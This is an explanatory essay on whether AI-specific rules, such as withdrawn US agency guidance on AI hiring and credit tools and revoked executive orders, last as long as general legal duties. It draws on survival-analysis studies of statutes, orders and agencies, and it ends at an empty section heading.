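# How durable are AI-specific rules compared with general legal duties?

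## AI-specific rules, general legal duties and what it means for a rule to last

Artificial intelligence (AI) is subject both to rules written for it and to older legal duties that apply to any technology. Hiring software in the United States falls under both. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, removed from its website the documents explaining how that law applies to AI hiring tools. They were still missing in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). Meanwhile, a discrimination suit continued against the software company Workday over such a tool. In November 2026 Workday was asking a federal judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the suit's age claim, Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI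 Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The federal statutes behind the suit, some from the 1960s and none later than 1990, do not mention AI.

Since 2022 governments have issued many rules for AI and then withdrawn, postponed or narrowed a good number of them, some before they applied. Naming a technology may make a rule less durable, but AI rules also differ from general legal duties in age and legal form, and those differences could explain much of the gap in durability. The AI rules are recent, and many took legal forms that an incoming government can cancel in a day, while most of the general duties are decades old and sit in statutes or long lines of court decisions.

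### Where the line runs

An AI-specific rule is a law, regulation, order or guidance document whose duties arise from the use or development of AI or automated decision systems. A general duty, such as the duty not to discriminate, not to deceive customers or to take reasonable care, applies whatever technology a person uses. If an employer could avoid a duty by going back to reading résumés by hand, the duty is AI-specific.

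Some laws fall close to the line between AI-specific and general. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products and expressly counts software as a product, which brings in AI systems. The directive is still general, because the maker of a defective ladder owes the same duty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, is AI-specific by the trigger test. Outside certain exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It does not cover decisions that a human really makes. The EU adopted the article in 2016, and a forerunner dates from 1995, long before modern AI. This history counts against the view that AI-specific rules cannot last.

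Guidance that explains an old statute is separate from the duty it explains. The EEOC's document of May 2023, which Manatt's *EEOC Takes On Title VII and AI* summarizes, dealt with software that employers use to hire, promote or fire, and with how to tell whether it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The document was AI-specific, but it explained a general duty under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, sex, religion and other traits. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that such documents do not change the law and that this one was an attempt to help employers understand existing doctrine. Removing it did not end any legal obligation, so a tally that counts it as one lost AI rule overstates how much law disappeared.

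Illinois and California have written AI into their general discrimination law, as the National Law Review describes. Since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates the state's Human Rights Act by using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and it must tell applicants and employees that it uses AI. California's regulations, in effect since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes or facilitates an employment decision and require employers to keep the related records for four years. If both states removed the references to AI, the Illinois notice requirement would disappear, but much of the ban on discrimination would remain because Title VII also bans discrimination. Each provision of such laws therefore has to be classified separately as AI-specific or general.

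### Who can undo a rule, and how

How easily a government can reverse a rule depends heavily on the rule's legal form. The table lists the American forms, roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The sitting president; Congress, if the order rests on power that Congress delegated | A new order; a statute |
| Guidance | The agency that issued it; Congress | An agency decision, usually without public consultation; a statute |
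| Regulation | The agency; Congress; a court | A proposal, public comments and reasons that survive court review; a statute or fast-track resolution; a successful lawsuit |
| Statute | The legislature; a court | A new statute; a ruling that the old one is unconstitutional |
| Court-made law | The same court or a higher one; the legislature | A later ruling in a suitable case; a statute |

An executive order is a president's written directive. Its legal force comes either from the president's own constitutional powers or from power delegated by Congress, according to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021). Any later president can generally revoke it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI ended on the day his successor took office, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* recounts. Orders on other subjects have also been revoked when the parties disagreed about them. The Congressional Research Service's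 *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) follows one policy, tighter White House control over agency guidance, through four presidencies. George W. Bush imposed it by order in 2007, Barack Obama revoked that order, Donald Trump brought back similar requirements in 2019, and Joe Biden revoked those on his first day. But an order can last if no president chooses to revoke it. The order that governs how presidents issue executive orders dates from 1962 and, with amendments, was still in use when Richards wrote.

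Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law, or its statement of how it plans to use its discretion, and generally isn't binding by itself. The Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute on how agencies make rules, lets agencies issue and revoke guidance without public comment. Like the hiring pages, some documents unrelated to AI have been withdrawn. The EEOC voted to revoke its 2024 guidance on workplace harassment with immediate effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Votes to Revoke 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*. On June 29, 2026, it voted to rescind two policy documents on affirmative action that were about 40 years old (EEOC, 2026). It also planned to rescind the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, with final action due in November 2026, according to a later National Law Review article.

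So guidance is fragile whether or not it concerns AI, and the affirmative action documents were reversed despite being four decades old. But this evidence is narrow because the reversals all come from one agency in one political period, and it doesn't show how much other old guidance survived.

A regulation has the force of law and takes longer to repeal, because the agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a new rule. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) lists what a court looks for when it reviews a repeal, which is an explanation of the change, good reasons for it, an answer to factual findings that supported the old rule, and attention to people who had relied on it. Postponing a published regulation generally takes the same procedure. A finished regulation that awaits publication lacks this protection, which makes being new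 a legal weakness as well as a political one. The agency can simply withdraw the regulation, and new administrations routinely order agencies to do so.

The EEOC withdrew its harassment guidance at once, but to end the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, it had to begin with a proposed rule. It approved the proposal by 2 votes to 1 on July 21, 2026, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* advised employers to keep preparing their 2026 reports in the meantime.

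Congress can repeal a federal statute only by passing a new one, which the president must sign unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A president can tell agencies to stop enforcing a statute but cannot repeal it. In the European Union, a "regulation" such as the General Data Protection Regulation is what Americans would call a statute. The European Commission proposes a change to it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree.

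Court-made law grows out of decisions in individual cases. No official can withdraw it. The court that made a ruling, or a higher one, can depart from it only when a suitable dispute comes along. A legislature can override it at any time, unless the ruling rests on the constitution. A federal trial judge's ruling binds no other judge, and early decisions about AI often come from trial courts. A legislature can also make a court's rule more durable by enacting it. In 1971 the Supreme Court read Title VII as covering practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to do so. It narrowed that reading in 1989, and in 1991 Congress wrote the principle into the statute.

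### The general duties in outline

That principle is disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended the disadvantage. Suppose a screening program passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is 30/50, or 60 percent, of the men's. The EEOC's deleted guidance endorsed a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80 percent suggests disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*. The employer can still defend the program by showing that it is job-related and that the business needs it. The other type of claim, disparate treatment, requires proof that the employer treated people differently because of a protected trait. That is hard to show when no person made a traceable decision, so claims about AI rely heavily on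 disparate impact.

Unfair or deceptive practices law is the general standard of consumer protection, found in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and in similar state statutes. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A company that advertises, without evidence, that its chatbot is as accurate as a doctor risks a charge of deception, whatever software the chatbot runs on.

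Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone the defendant owed that care. The injured person has to show what a careful company would have done. Under product liability, the maker or seller is liable if a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury, often without proof of fault. Whether a court treats an AI system as a product or a service can therefore greatly affect what the injured person has to prove.

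Who may sue matters as much as what the duty requires. A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public authority to act. Title VII provides one, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act does not, so consumers who want to sue for deception usually need a state statute.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. "Floor preemption" displaces only the state laws that are weaker than the federal one. A new statute may also include a savings clause, which states which other laws it leaves untouched. A broad federal AI statute with a narrow savings clause could displace general state duties along with the states' AI rules.

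### Three measures of durability

A rule's durability can mean how long its text stays in force, how long its substance stays intact, or how long it continues to be enforced. A reversal is the withdrawal, repeal, postponement or substantial narrowing of a rule.

In a hypothetical case, a state passes a statute in 2025 that requires every landlord who ranks tenants by software to commission a yearly bias audit. Only the state housing department may enforce it. If the legislature later exempts all landlords with fewer than 5,000 apartments, the text is still in force but most of its substance is gone. If the legislature instead changes nothing, but in 2027 a new governor closes the office that checks the audits, no landlord will have heard from the department for eight years by 2035. The rule will then have lasted ten years in text and substance, but not in enforcement.

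Something close to this has happened to a general duty under Title VII. Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact claims, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports, and the EEOC has cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labor economists needed for such cases. An internal memorandum described in *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* set out a plan to close all pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025. The statute itself did not change. People whose charges were closed were also expected to receive letters from the agency allowing them to sue in federal court, which the invented tenants could not do, but this leaves enforcement to private plaintiffs who can afford to sue.

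### Durability and constraint

A rule may last in all three senses without constraining companies. A rule constrains a company if the company acts differently than it would have without the rule. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. The city department in charge received two complaints in two years, the National Law Review reports, and when state auditors checked 32 employers' websites, they found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The law has stayed in force, but many employers may have ignored it.

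Short-lived rules can also constrain companies. Some commentators cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that companies feel pressure to follow guidance even when the agency does not intend it to be binding. A company that has built a testing program to satisfy the guidance may keep the program after the agency deletes the guidance.

How long a company expects a rule to last affects how much the rule constrains it. Roughly, a company that cares only about money complies when compliance costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million judgment, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a $300,000 compliance system pays for itself after three years. If the company expects repeal within one year, it has little reason to build the system. The odds of detection and the size of the penalty also matter, and even a permanent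 duty adds almost nothing to the expected loss if nobody can prove that the company broke it.

Constraint is also harder to observe than durability, because it depends on what a company would otherwise have done. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). It may do so because of discrimination law, but customers might have demanded the same tests anyway, and we cannot tell from the company's statement.

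## Why some rules outlast others: the arguments and the statistical studies

The case for expecting general duties to outlast AI-specific rules rests on four claims. A general duty still applies when technology changes. Many groups come to depend on it, and repealing it requires more people's consent. If agencies stop enforcing it, private plaintiffs still can. All four claims are plausible, but some of these advantages come from a rule's age or legal form, not its generality.

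### Whether naming a technology makes a rule go stale

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made the classic case for general rules at a conference on internet law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he compared the subject to an imaginary law school course about horses. Courts hear disputes over horse sales, kicks, races and veterinary care, but a student who wants to understand those cases should study contracts, property and torts. For computers, he likewise recommended developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to networks. He expected his knowledge of cyberspace to be out of date within five years, if not five months, and thought it futile to tailor law to such poor forecasts.

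A rule written around a technology relies on a forecast about that technology. If the forecast is wrong, the rule stops serving its purpose unless lawmakers amend it. Suppose a statute covers only AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the statute won't cover those models. The duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on a computing threshold, so the same change wouldn't make it outdated.

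Easterbrook himself was less favorable to general law than this suggests, because he thought much of it was too vague. Copyright law lets people copy without permission when the use is "fair". That doctrine survived the arrival of the photocopier, but decades later nobody could say in general when researchers might copy journal articles. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 over one such case in 1975, and in 1995 a divided appeals court ruled against copying for research inside a company. Easterbrook also wanted lawmakers to assign rights in ways that are easy to reverse, since they are likely to get the first assignment wrong, which implies that it can be good for a rule to be short-lived.

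In *The Law of the Horse*, Lawrence Lessig (1999), then at Harvard Law School, answered that old rules often depend on physical facts that a new technology removes. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to minors works fairly well in a shop. A website of the time had no easy way to tell, and the checks needed to enforce such a ban online were so costly that the Supreme Court held them unconstitutional in 1997. Privacy has the same problem. Shoppers notice a guard who follows them and writes down what they look at, and they can leave, but they do not notice a website that does this.

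Lessig identified four constraints on behavior: law, social norms, markets, and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the software. When the architecture changes, a law can lose much of its effect even if its text stays the same. Job discrimination law is vulnerable to this because intent is harder to prove when software makes the decision. California's record-keeping rule for hiring software may restore some of the lost evidence. Technology-specific rules of this kind can help keep a general duty effective.

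A "technology-neutral" law describes the conduct or result it covers and names no technology. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, notes that scholars and legislators overwhelmingly favor neutral drafting because they assume it makes statutes last longer and treats old and new technologies equally. He disputes this, identifies four problems inherent in the approach and calls it often self-defeating. US copyright law is the test case because Congress wrote the current Copyright Act in neutral terms partly to avoid revising it too often. A published response, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the criticism but attributes some of the errors to judges who did not apply the principle faithfully.

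That defense considerably weakens the case that broad wording makes a law durable. Broad words leave more to judges, who can change what a statute requires without changing its text. The Supreme Court did this to Title VII in 1989, when it narrowed disparate impact.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that surveillance statutes should name technologies because such statutes go out of date, which forces legislators to reconsider how much power the police should have. Another legal scholar, Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguished several problems that technological change creates for law in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), including obsolete rules and uncertainty about how existing rules apply. Obsolescence mainly threatens specific rules, but uncertainty affects general duties at least as much, for example when it is unclear whether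 an AI system is a product or a service.

General duties also tend to be enforced late. Lessig described copyright, defamation and obscenity law as threats of punishment after a violation, and a negligence suit begins only once somebody has been hurt. The threat can still deter, but it works poorly when the harm would be too large for the defendant to pay for or too spread out for anyone to trace. So a legislature that expects its general duties to last may still want rules on testing or reporting that apply before any harm occurs.

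### Dependent groups and the votes needed for repeal

Repealing a statute is harder than passing one, according to the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, who wrote a history of congressional repeals with Nathaniel Birkhead. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa explains that sponsors of a new law can change its contents to win votes, while sponsors of a repeal can only offer a return to the way things were before. Groups that benefit from the law will lobby to keep it, but the gains from repeal are often spread thinly over everyone else. The party that passed the law will also defend it as part of its reputation.

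He and Birkhead checked the basic claim by classifying every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years as a reauthorization, an amendment, an appropriation, a repeal or a new law. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after the two researchers controlled for other features of the bills.

These obstacles protect every statute, including one about AI. A general duty has an extra advantage where several laws impose it. An employer that discriminates may violate Title VII, a state statute and a city ordinance. If each had a 10 percent chance of repeal over a decade, and the chances were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1 percent. One political movement can attack all three, so the real chances are not independent, but the overlap still makes the duty more likely to last.

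A rule's survival depends less on how many people benefit than on whether they know they benefit and can organize to defend it. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center that a policy is likely to run into trouble when its benefits are diffuse and its costs fall heavily on a few groups. An AI audit requirement fits that description, because job applicants may never learn that software ranked them, while the companies that pay for audits know what they cost. General duties can have diffuse benefits too. A ban on unfair business practices helps all consumers a little, and few of them have heard of it. But it spreads its costs over every industry, so no single industry has as strong a reason to fight it.

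Legislators may repeal provisions that impose real burdens even when the rest of the law survives. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, outlasted years of Republican attempts at repeal. But Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero, and it repealed a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control Medicare spending. Patashnik notes that economists who helped design the law had expected some of the lost measures to matter most for controlling costs. A rule that burdens nobody gives nobody a reason to repeal it, so a long life can be a sign of weakness. New York City's little-enforced audit law for hiring tools may be an example.

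### Private plaintiffs as a backstop

The Workday suit illustrates the claim about private enforcement, because it continued after the EEOC withdrew from disparate impact cases. To stop such suits, a president has to persuade Congress or the courts, which takes far longer than redirecting an agency.

Courts can, however, block private enforcement. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce disparate impact regulations for federally funded programs. The regulations stayed in force, but enforcing them then depended on the agencies.

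Technology-specific statutes can also allow private suits. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints and face scans, lets injured people sue, and plaintiffs have used it heavily. The statute had lasted 16 years when, in 2024, the Illinois legislature limited the damages, partly because of these suits, by treating repeated scans of one person as a single violation.

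### How researchers measure the life of a rule

To find out which of these forces matter most, researchers need data on many rules, including rules still in force. An average based only on repealed laws would leave out every law still in force. Researchers usually use survival analysis, which counts a rule still in force as having lasted at least until the data end. Epidemiologists use the same method to study how long patients live with a disease, as Ragusa explains in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*.

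The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a rule that has lasted until now will end in the next period. If presidents revoke 10 of 100 orders in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, the hazard is 10 percent in both years, although fewer orders end in the second. A common model, named after the statistician David Cox, writes the hazard of a rule at age t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

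h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, each x is a feature of the rule or its political setting, and each b measures how much that feature changes the hazard. If x₁ equals 1 when the sitting president opposes the president who issued the order, and researchers estimate b₁ at 0.4, then opposition multiplies the hazard by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, at every age.

### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found support for her theory that an order's durability depends on both its fixed features and changing political conditions. Orders issued under divided government, when the president's party does not control Congress, tended to last longer. Thrower argues that presidents moderate these orders to avoid provoking Congress, which gives their successors less to object to.

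The estimates are fragile. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked the data and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders whose revocation was attributed to the wrong president. Correcting these errors changed the results little, but adding or removing control variables could make most of the main effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The most robust result was that presidents tend to revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with.

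Their own analysis covers about 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to January 2021. Presidents have never formally revoked about 75 percent of them, which conflicts with the common view that executive orders are short-lived. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive", about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's data. Without it, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about 25 percent to about 19 percent. Many of those orders had stayed on the books for decades only because nobody had bothered to remove them, so the survival of an order's text is poor evidence that anyone was still following it.

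An order's content can also change without the order being revoked. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some overlap. Less than 1 percent of the amendments essentially rewrote the order.

Lowande and Poznansky also compared the durability of orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff with that of orders that only set policy for the future. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. In a statistical model covering only the next full presidential term, the baseline chance of revocation was 11 percent. It was about 6.6 percentage points lower for orders that moved or assigned something, and about 4.5 points higher when the next president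 came from the other party.

One of their cases shows how an order's effects can outlast its text. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles, from local police. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the military had already destroyed much of the equipment, and the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received. By contrast, an order that tells agencies to test AI systems before using them works only as long as someone keeps doing the tests.

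The 2025 change of administration was far outside the historical pattern. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counts 91 Biden orders that Trump revoked in January and February 2025, more than half of the 162 that Biden had signed. One order revoked 67 of them, including Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI. Lawfare calls this the most extensive set of revocations ever made in one order, but Reagan's 1986 order revoked more than five times as many. The orders Reagan revoked had already lapsed in practice, while Trump ended policies that were still operating. For an AI order issued by a president of the other party, recent experience is probably a better guide than the 75 percent average.

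### Whether weak legal form causes short lives

Executive orders may also be short-lived because of who asks for them. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, argues that interest groups too weak to get legislation get executive action instead and are later too weak to defend it, while strong groups get statutes and have the strength to keep them. By this argument, orders would not last as long as statutes even if the two were equally easy to repeal.

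Foster models this formally. Policy is a point on a line, today's policy is 0, and a group on the left wants to move it left. Congress's preferred point is c + k_R − k_L, where c is its starting preference and the k terms are what the right and left groups spend on influence. The president's preferred point shifts in the same way. A president who acts alone can move policy only to points between −d and d.

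Suppose c = 1 and d = 1, and a left-leaning president is in office. If the left group outspends the right by 0.5, Congress prefers 0.5 and will not legislate to the left, so the president acts alone and moves policy to −1. A later president with the same starting preference as Congress, facing the same spending, also prefers 0.5 and reverses the move. If the left group outspends the right by 3, Congress prefers −2 and passes a statute that sets policy there. Later politicians keep the statute because the group is strong enough to put the same pressure on them.

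In the model, a policy can also strengthen the group that wanted it. If the executive action at −1 raises the left's spending advantage from 0.5 to 3, the next president will not reverse it. Foster's example is cannabis. The Obama Justice Department issued memos telling prosecutors not to spend resources on state-legal cannabis markets, and an industry grew up in those states. Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memos in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that federal enforcement had resumed. By contrast, Republican presidents since Reagan have imposed a ban on US funding for foreign groups that promote abortion access, and Democratic presidents have lifted it each time. Foster does not deny that statutes are also legally harder to repeal, and a model with two illustrative cases cannot show how much of the difference in durability comes from group strength.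 But the model does imply that putting a weakly supported AI rule into a statute may protect it less than its sponsors expect.

### Statutes, programs and agencies

Statutes change more often than their formal protection suggests. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amended significant laws. Laws passed by diverse coalitions, for example under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart, tended to be amended sooner than laws passed by strong, unified coalitions.

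Other evidence suggests the opposite. Patashnik reports a finding by Ragusa and Birkhead that a law backed by all of the majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party. In *The roots of legislative durability*, Whyman (2016) traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 and concluded that deliberation and compromise make law last. The studies may conflict because they measure different events. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, including those that strengthened a law rather than reversed it. A compromise could need frequent amendment and still be safe from repeal, because both parties have a stake in it.

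Outright repeal depends most on the state of the majority party. Ragusa and Birkhead collected major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found them most likely when a party was united and had just returned to power after a long absence. They estimate that, for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, an increase of one standard deviation in party unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal, raising it by 208 percent. Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially likely to be repealed.

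Federal programs face similar risks. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that they were commonly restructured or terminated, especially when the sitting Congress differed in party makeup from the one that had created the program. Patashnik reports from their work that, in each of its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended, and a 1 percent chance of being ended outright. At those rates, between a third and two fifths of programs would be changed or ended within a decade. About 15 percent end within 20 years. A constant 1 percent yearly risk would end about 18 percent, so the rounded figures are consistent with a risk that falls later.

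However, age does not reduce the risk from the start. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians end an agency only after learning how it performs, so the hazard should not simply decline with age. Their data on US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 supported this, contrary to the old belief that an agency becomes safer every year. Ragusa and Birkhead found a comparable pattern for statutes, whose risk of repeal climbs for about ten years after passage and then drops sharply. Every AI rule issued since 2022 is still in that first decade.

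Ragusa applied this to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy. He expected the companies and Republican districts that received the money to make wholesale repeal difficult. Congress did leave the statute in place, but in July 2025 it ended or shortened many of the energy tax credits, which proved less durable than he had expected.

### Specificity, age and legal form

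Isolating the effect of naming AI requires comparing rules of the same age and legal form. Foster's argument implies that the comparison must also hold group strength constant. The cases below differ in specificity, age and form.

| Rule | Specific to AI or automated decisions? | Legal form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors | No | Executive order | Revoked after 59 years |
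| 2023 order on AI | Yes | Executive order | Revoked after about 15 months |
| Energy credits in the Inflation Reduction Act | No | Statute | Narrowed after 3 years |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Yes | Statute | Postponed before it applied |
| Limits on automated decisions in EU privacy law | Yes | EU regulation | Adopted in 2016, with a forerunner from 1995 |

The most instructive case is Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order, which imposed a general duty and survived for nearly six decades under presidents of both parties until a president revoked it with one signature, as Lawfare reports. The order was general and long-standing, but that did not make up for the weakness of its legal form. The energy credits had the stronger form of a statute and did not concern AI, yet Congress cut them while they were still new. These cases can disprove a simple rule such as "general duties last", but because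 they were selected, they cannot show how large any effect is.

None of the studies above reports an estimate of how naming a technology affects a rule's survival. A proper test would add specificity to the Cox model alongside legal form and use the baseline hazard to account for age. The data would also need to include AI rules and general duties of the same age and form. If every AI rule were a young executive order and every general duty an old statute, the model could not separate the effect of specificity from those of age and legal form.

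For comparison, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton ran a survival model of national constitutions since 1789 in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), concluded that detailed constitutions tend to last longer than vague ones. This undercuts the idea that broad wording is always safer, although being detailed is different from naming a technology.

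### Survivorship bias

The general duties that people cite today are the ones that survived. Patashnik makes this point about the saying that government programs are immortal, noting that people think of Social Security and forget the programs that ended. Reasoning from the survivors alone, known as survivorship bias, can make general duties seem more durable than AI-specific rules even if they are not.

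Suppose legislators created 100 general duties in 1966 and 100 AI rules in 2023, and each has a 1 percent chance of repeal each year. By 2026, about 55 of the general duties remain and about 3 of the AI rules have been repealed. Someone who compares the general duties still in force with the recent AI repeals sees about 55 duties that have lasted 60 years alongside AI rules that failed within three. The roughly 45 repealed general duties are missing from this comparison, so general duties look more durable even though the yearly risk was identical.

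The same process can make rules seem to grow safer with age when they do not. If 50 fragile rules each have a 20 percent chance of repeal per year and 50 sturdy ones each have a 1 percent chance, the average starts at 10.5 percent. After ten years, most of the fragile rules are gone and the average for the remainder has dropped to about 3 percent, though no individual rule has become safer. This may explain some of the drop in repeals after the first decade, with entrenchment explaining the rest. If so, a young AI rule that only a weak group supports will not become secure just by lasting longer.

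The remedy is to track every rule created in a given period, including the forgotten ones. Whyman's record of federal provisions has this structure. A researcher could mark which provisions name a technology and compare them with others passed in the same year. That would hold age and form constant, but it would cover only federal statutes, leaving out the orders and guidance in which much federal AI policy began.

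## Federal AI orders and agency guidance in the United States

Between 2022 and early 2025, federal AI policy consisted mostly of executive orders and guidance, which a new administration can undo faster than other kinds of rules. Six prominent documents from those years ended within 16 weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. But his administration also withdrew many documents unrelated to AI, and it kept one set of AI rules largely intact.

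### From issue to withdrawal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the broadest of the six. It directed agencies to address AI risks to safety, privacy and civil rights through regulation and enforcement. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilization, to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked orders and memoranda, and this order is the only one about AI.

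Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. On January 27 the EEOC took down its AI documents (National Law Review, 2025, *The Changing Landscape of AI*). One was the May 2023 document on Title VII. The other, from May 2022, explained how hiring software can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, for example by screening out people because of a disability. It also advised employers to ask vendors about accessibility before adopting a tool (Cullen, 2025, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*).

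The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) polices discrimination by companies with federal contracts. It issued AI guidance on April 29, 2024, according to K&L Gates' *OFCCP Guidance Expands Federal Scrutiny of Artificial Intelligence Use by Employers* (2024). The guidance was still online on January 31, 2025, but three weeks later Cooley reported that it had been removed.

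The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal law on lending and credit reports, explained older statutes in two "circulars", which are notices to the agencies that enforce those statutes. The bureau published Circular 2022-03, on lenders whose algorithms are too complex to explain, on May 26, 2022 (Goodwin, *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action*, 2022). Circular 2024-06 covered reports and scores on workers that employers buy from other companies (CFPB, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*, 2024). The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025.

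| Document | Issued | Withdrawn or removed | Life in months | Older duty beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 14.7 | None for the reporting of safety tests; civil rights and consumer law for other parts |
| EEOC document on AI and disability | May 2022 | January 27, 2025 | About 32 | Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) |
| EEOC document on AI and Title VII | May 18, 2023 | January 27, 2025 | 20.3 | Title VII (1964) |
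| Labor Department contractor guidance | April 29, 2024 | Between January 31 and February 21, 2025 | About 9.5 | Executive Order 11246 (1965) and Title VII |
| CFPB Circular 2022-03 | May 26, 2022 | May 12, 2025 | 35.5 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) |
| CFPB Circular 2024-06 | October 24, 2024 | May 12, 2025 | 6.6 | Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) |

The EEOC deleted its pages without a vote of its commissioners. The CFPB published a formal notice of withdrawal but left the text of its circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), on its website, where it remained in July 2026.

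### Why the average life misleads

The six documents lasted about 20 months on average, and all six ended within 16 weeks of Trump's inauguration. Until then, they had been in force for a combined 110 months or so, and none had been withdrawn.

Suppose each document had faced the same risk of withdrawal every month. Six withdrawals in about 119 months of combined life would put that risk at roughly 5 percent. The chance of getting through the first 110 of those months without a withdrawal would then have been 0.95¹¹⁰, or less than half a percent. The risk therefore varied by administration, from close to zero under the one that wrote the documents to very high under the next.

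The six documents lasted an average of 20 months, more than 18 of them before Trump's inauguration. The average therefore mostly reflects how late in Biden's term the documents were issued. Circular 2022-03 lasted more than five times as long as Circular 2024-06, although both had the same legal protection, because the CFPB issued it 29 months earlier. A survival model should count the six endings as close to one event. If Biden's party had kept the White House, all six documents might still be in force. Trump's AI orders, including Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws, are also vulnerable to a change of party in the White House.

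The average falls to about 15 months if it includes three more documents that Cooley lists as having disappeared in the same weeks. These were an April 2024 Labor Department bulletin on AI and federal employment laws such as those on wages and leave, which lasted roughly nine months; the department's October 2024 best practices for AI at work, which lasted roughly three months; and a December 2024 EEOC fact sheet on wearable devices that monitor employees, which lasted roughly one month.

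### How much law each withdrawal removed

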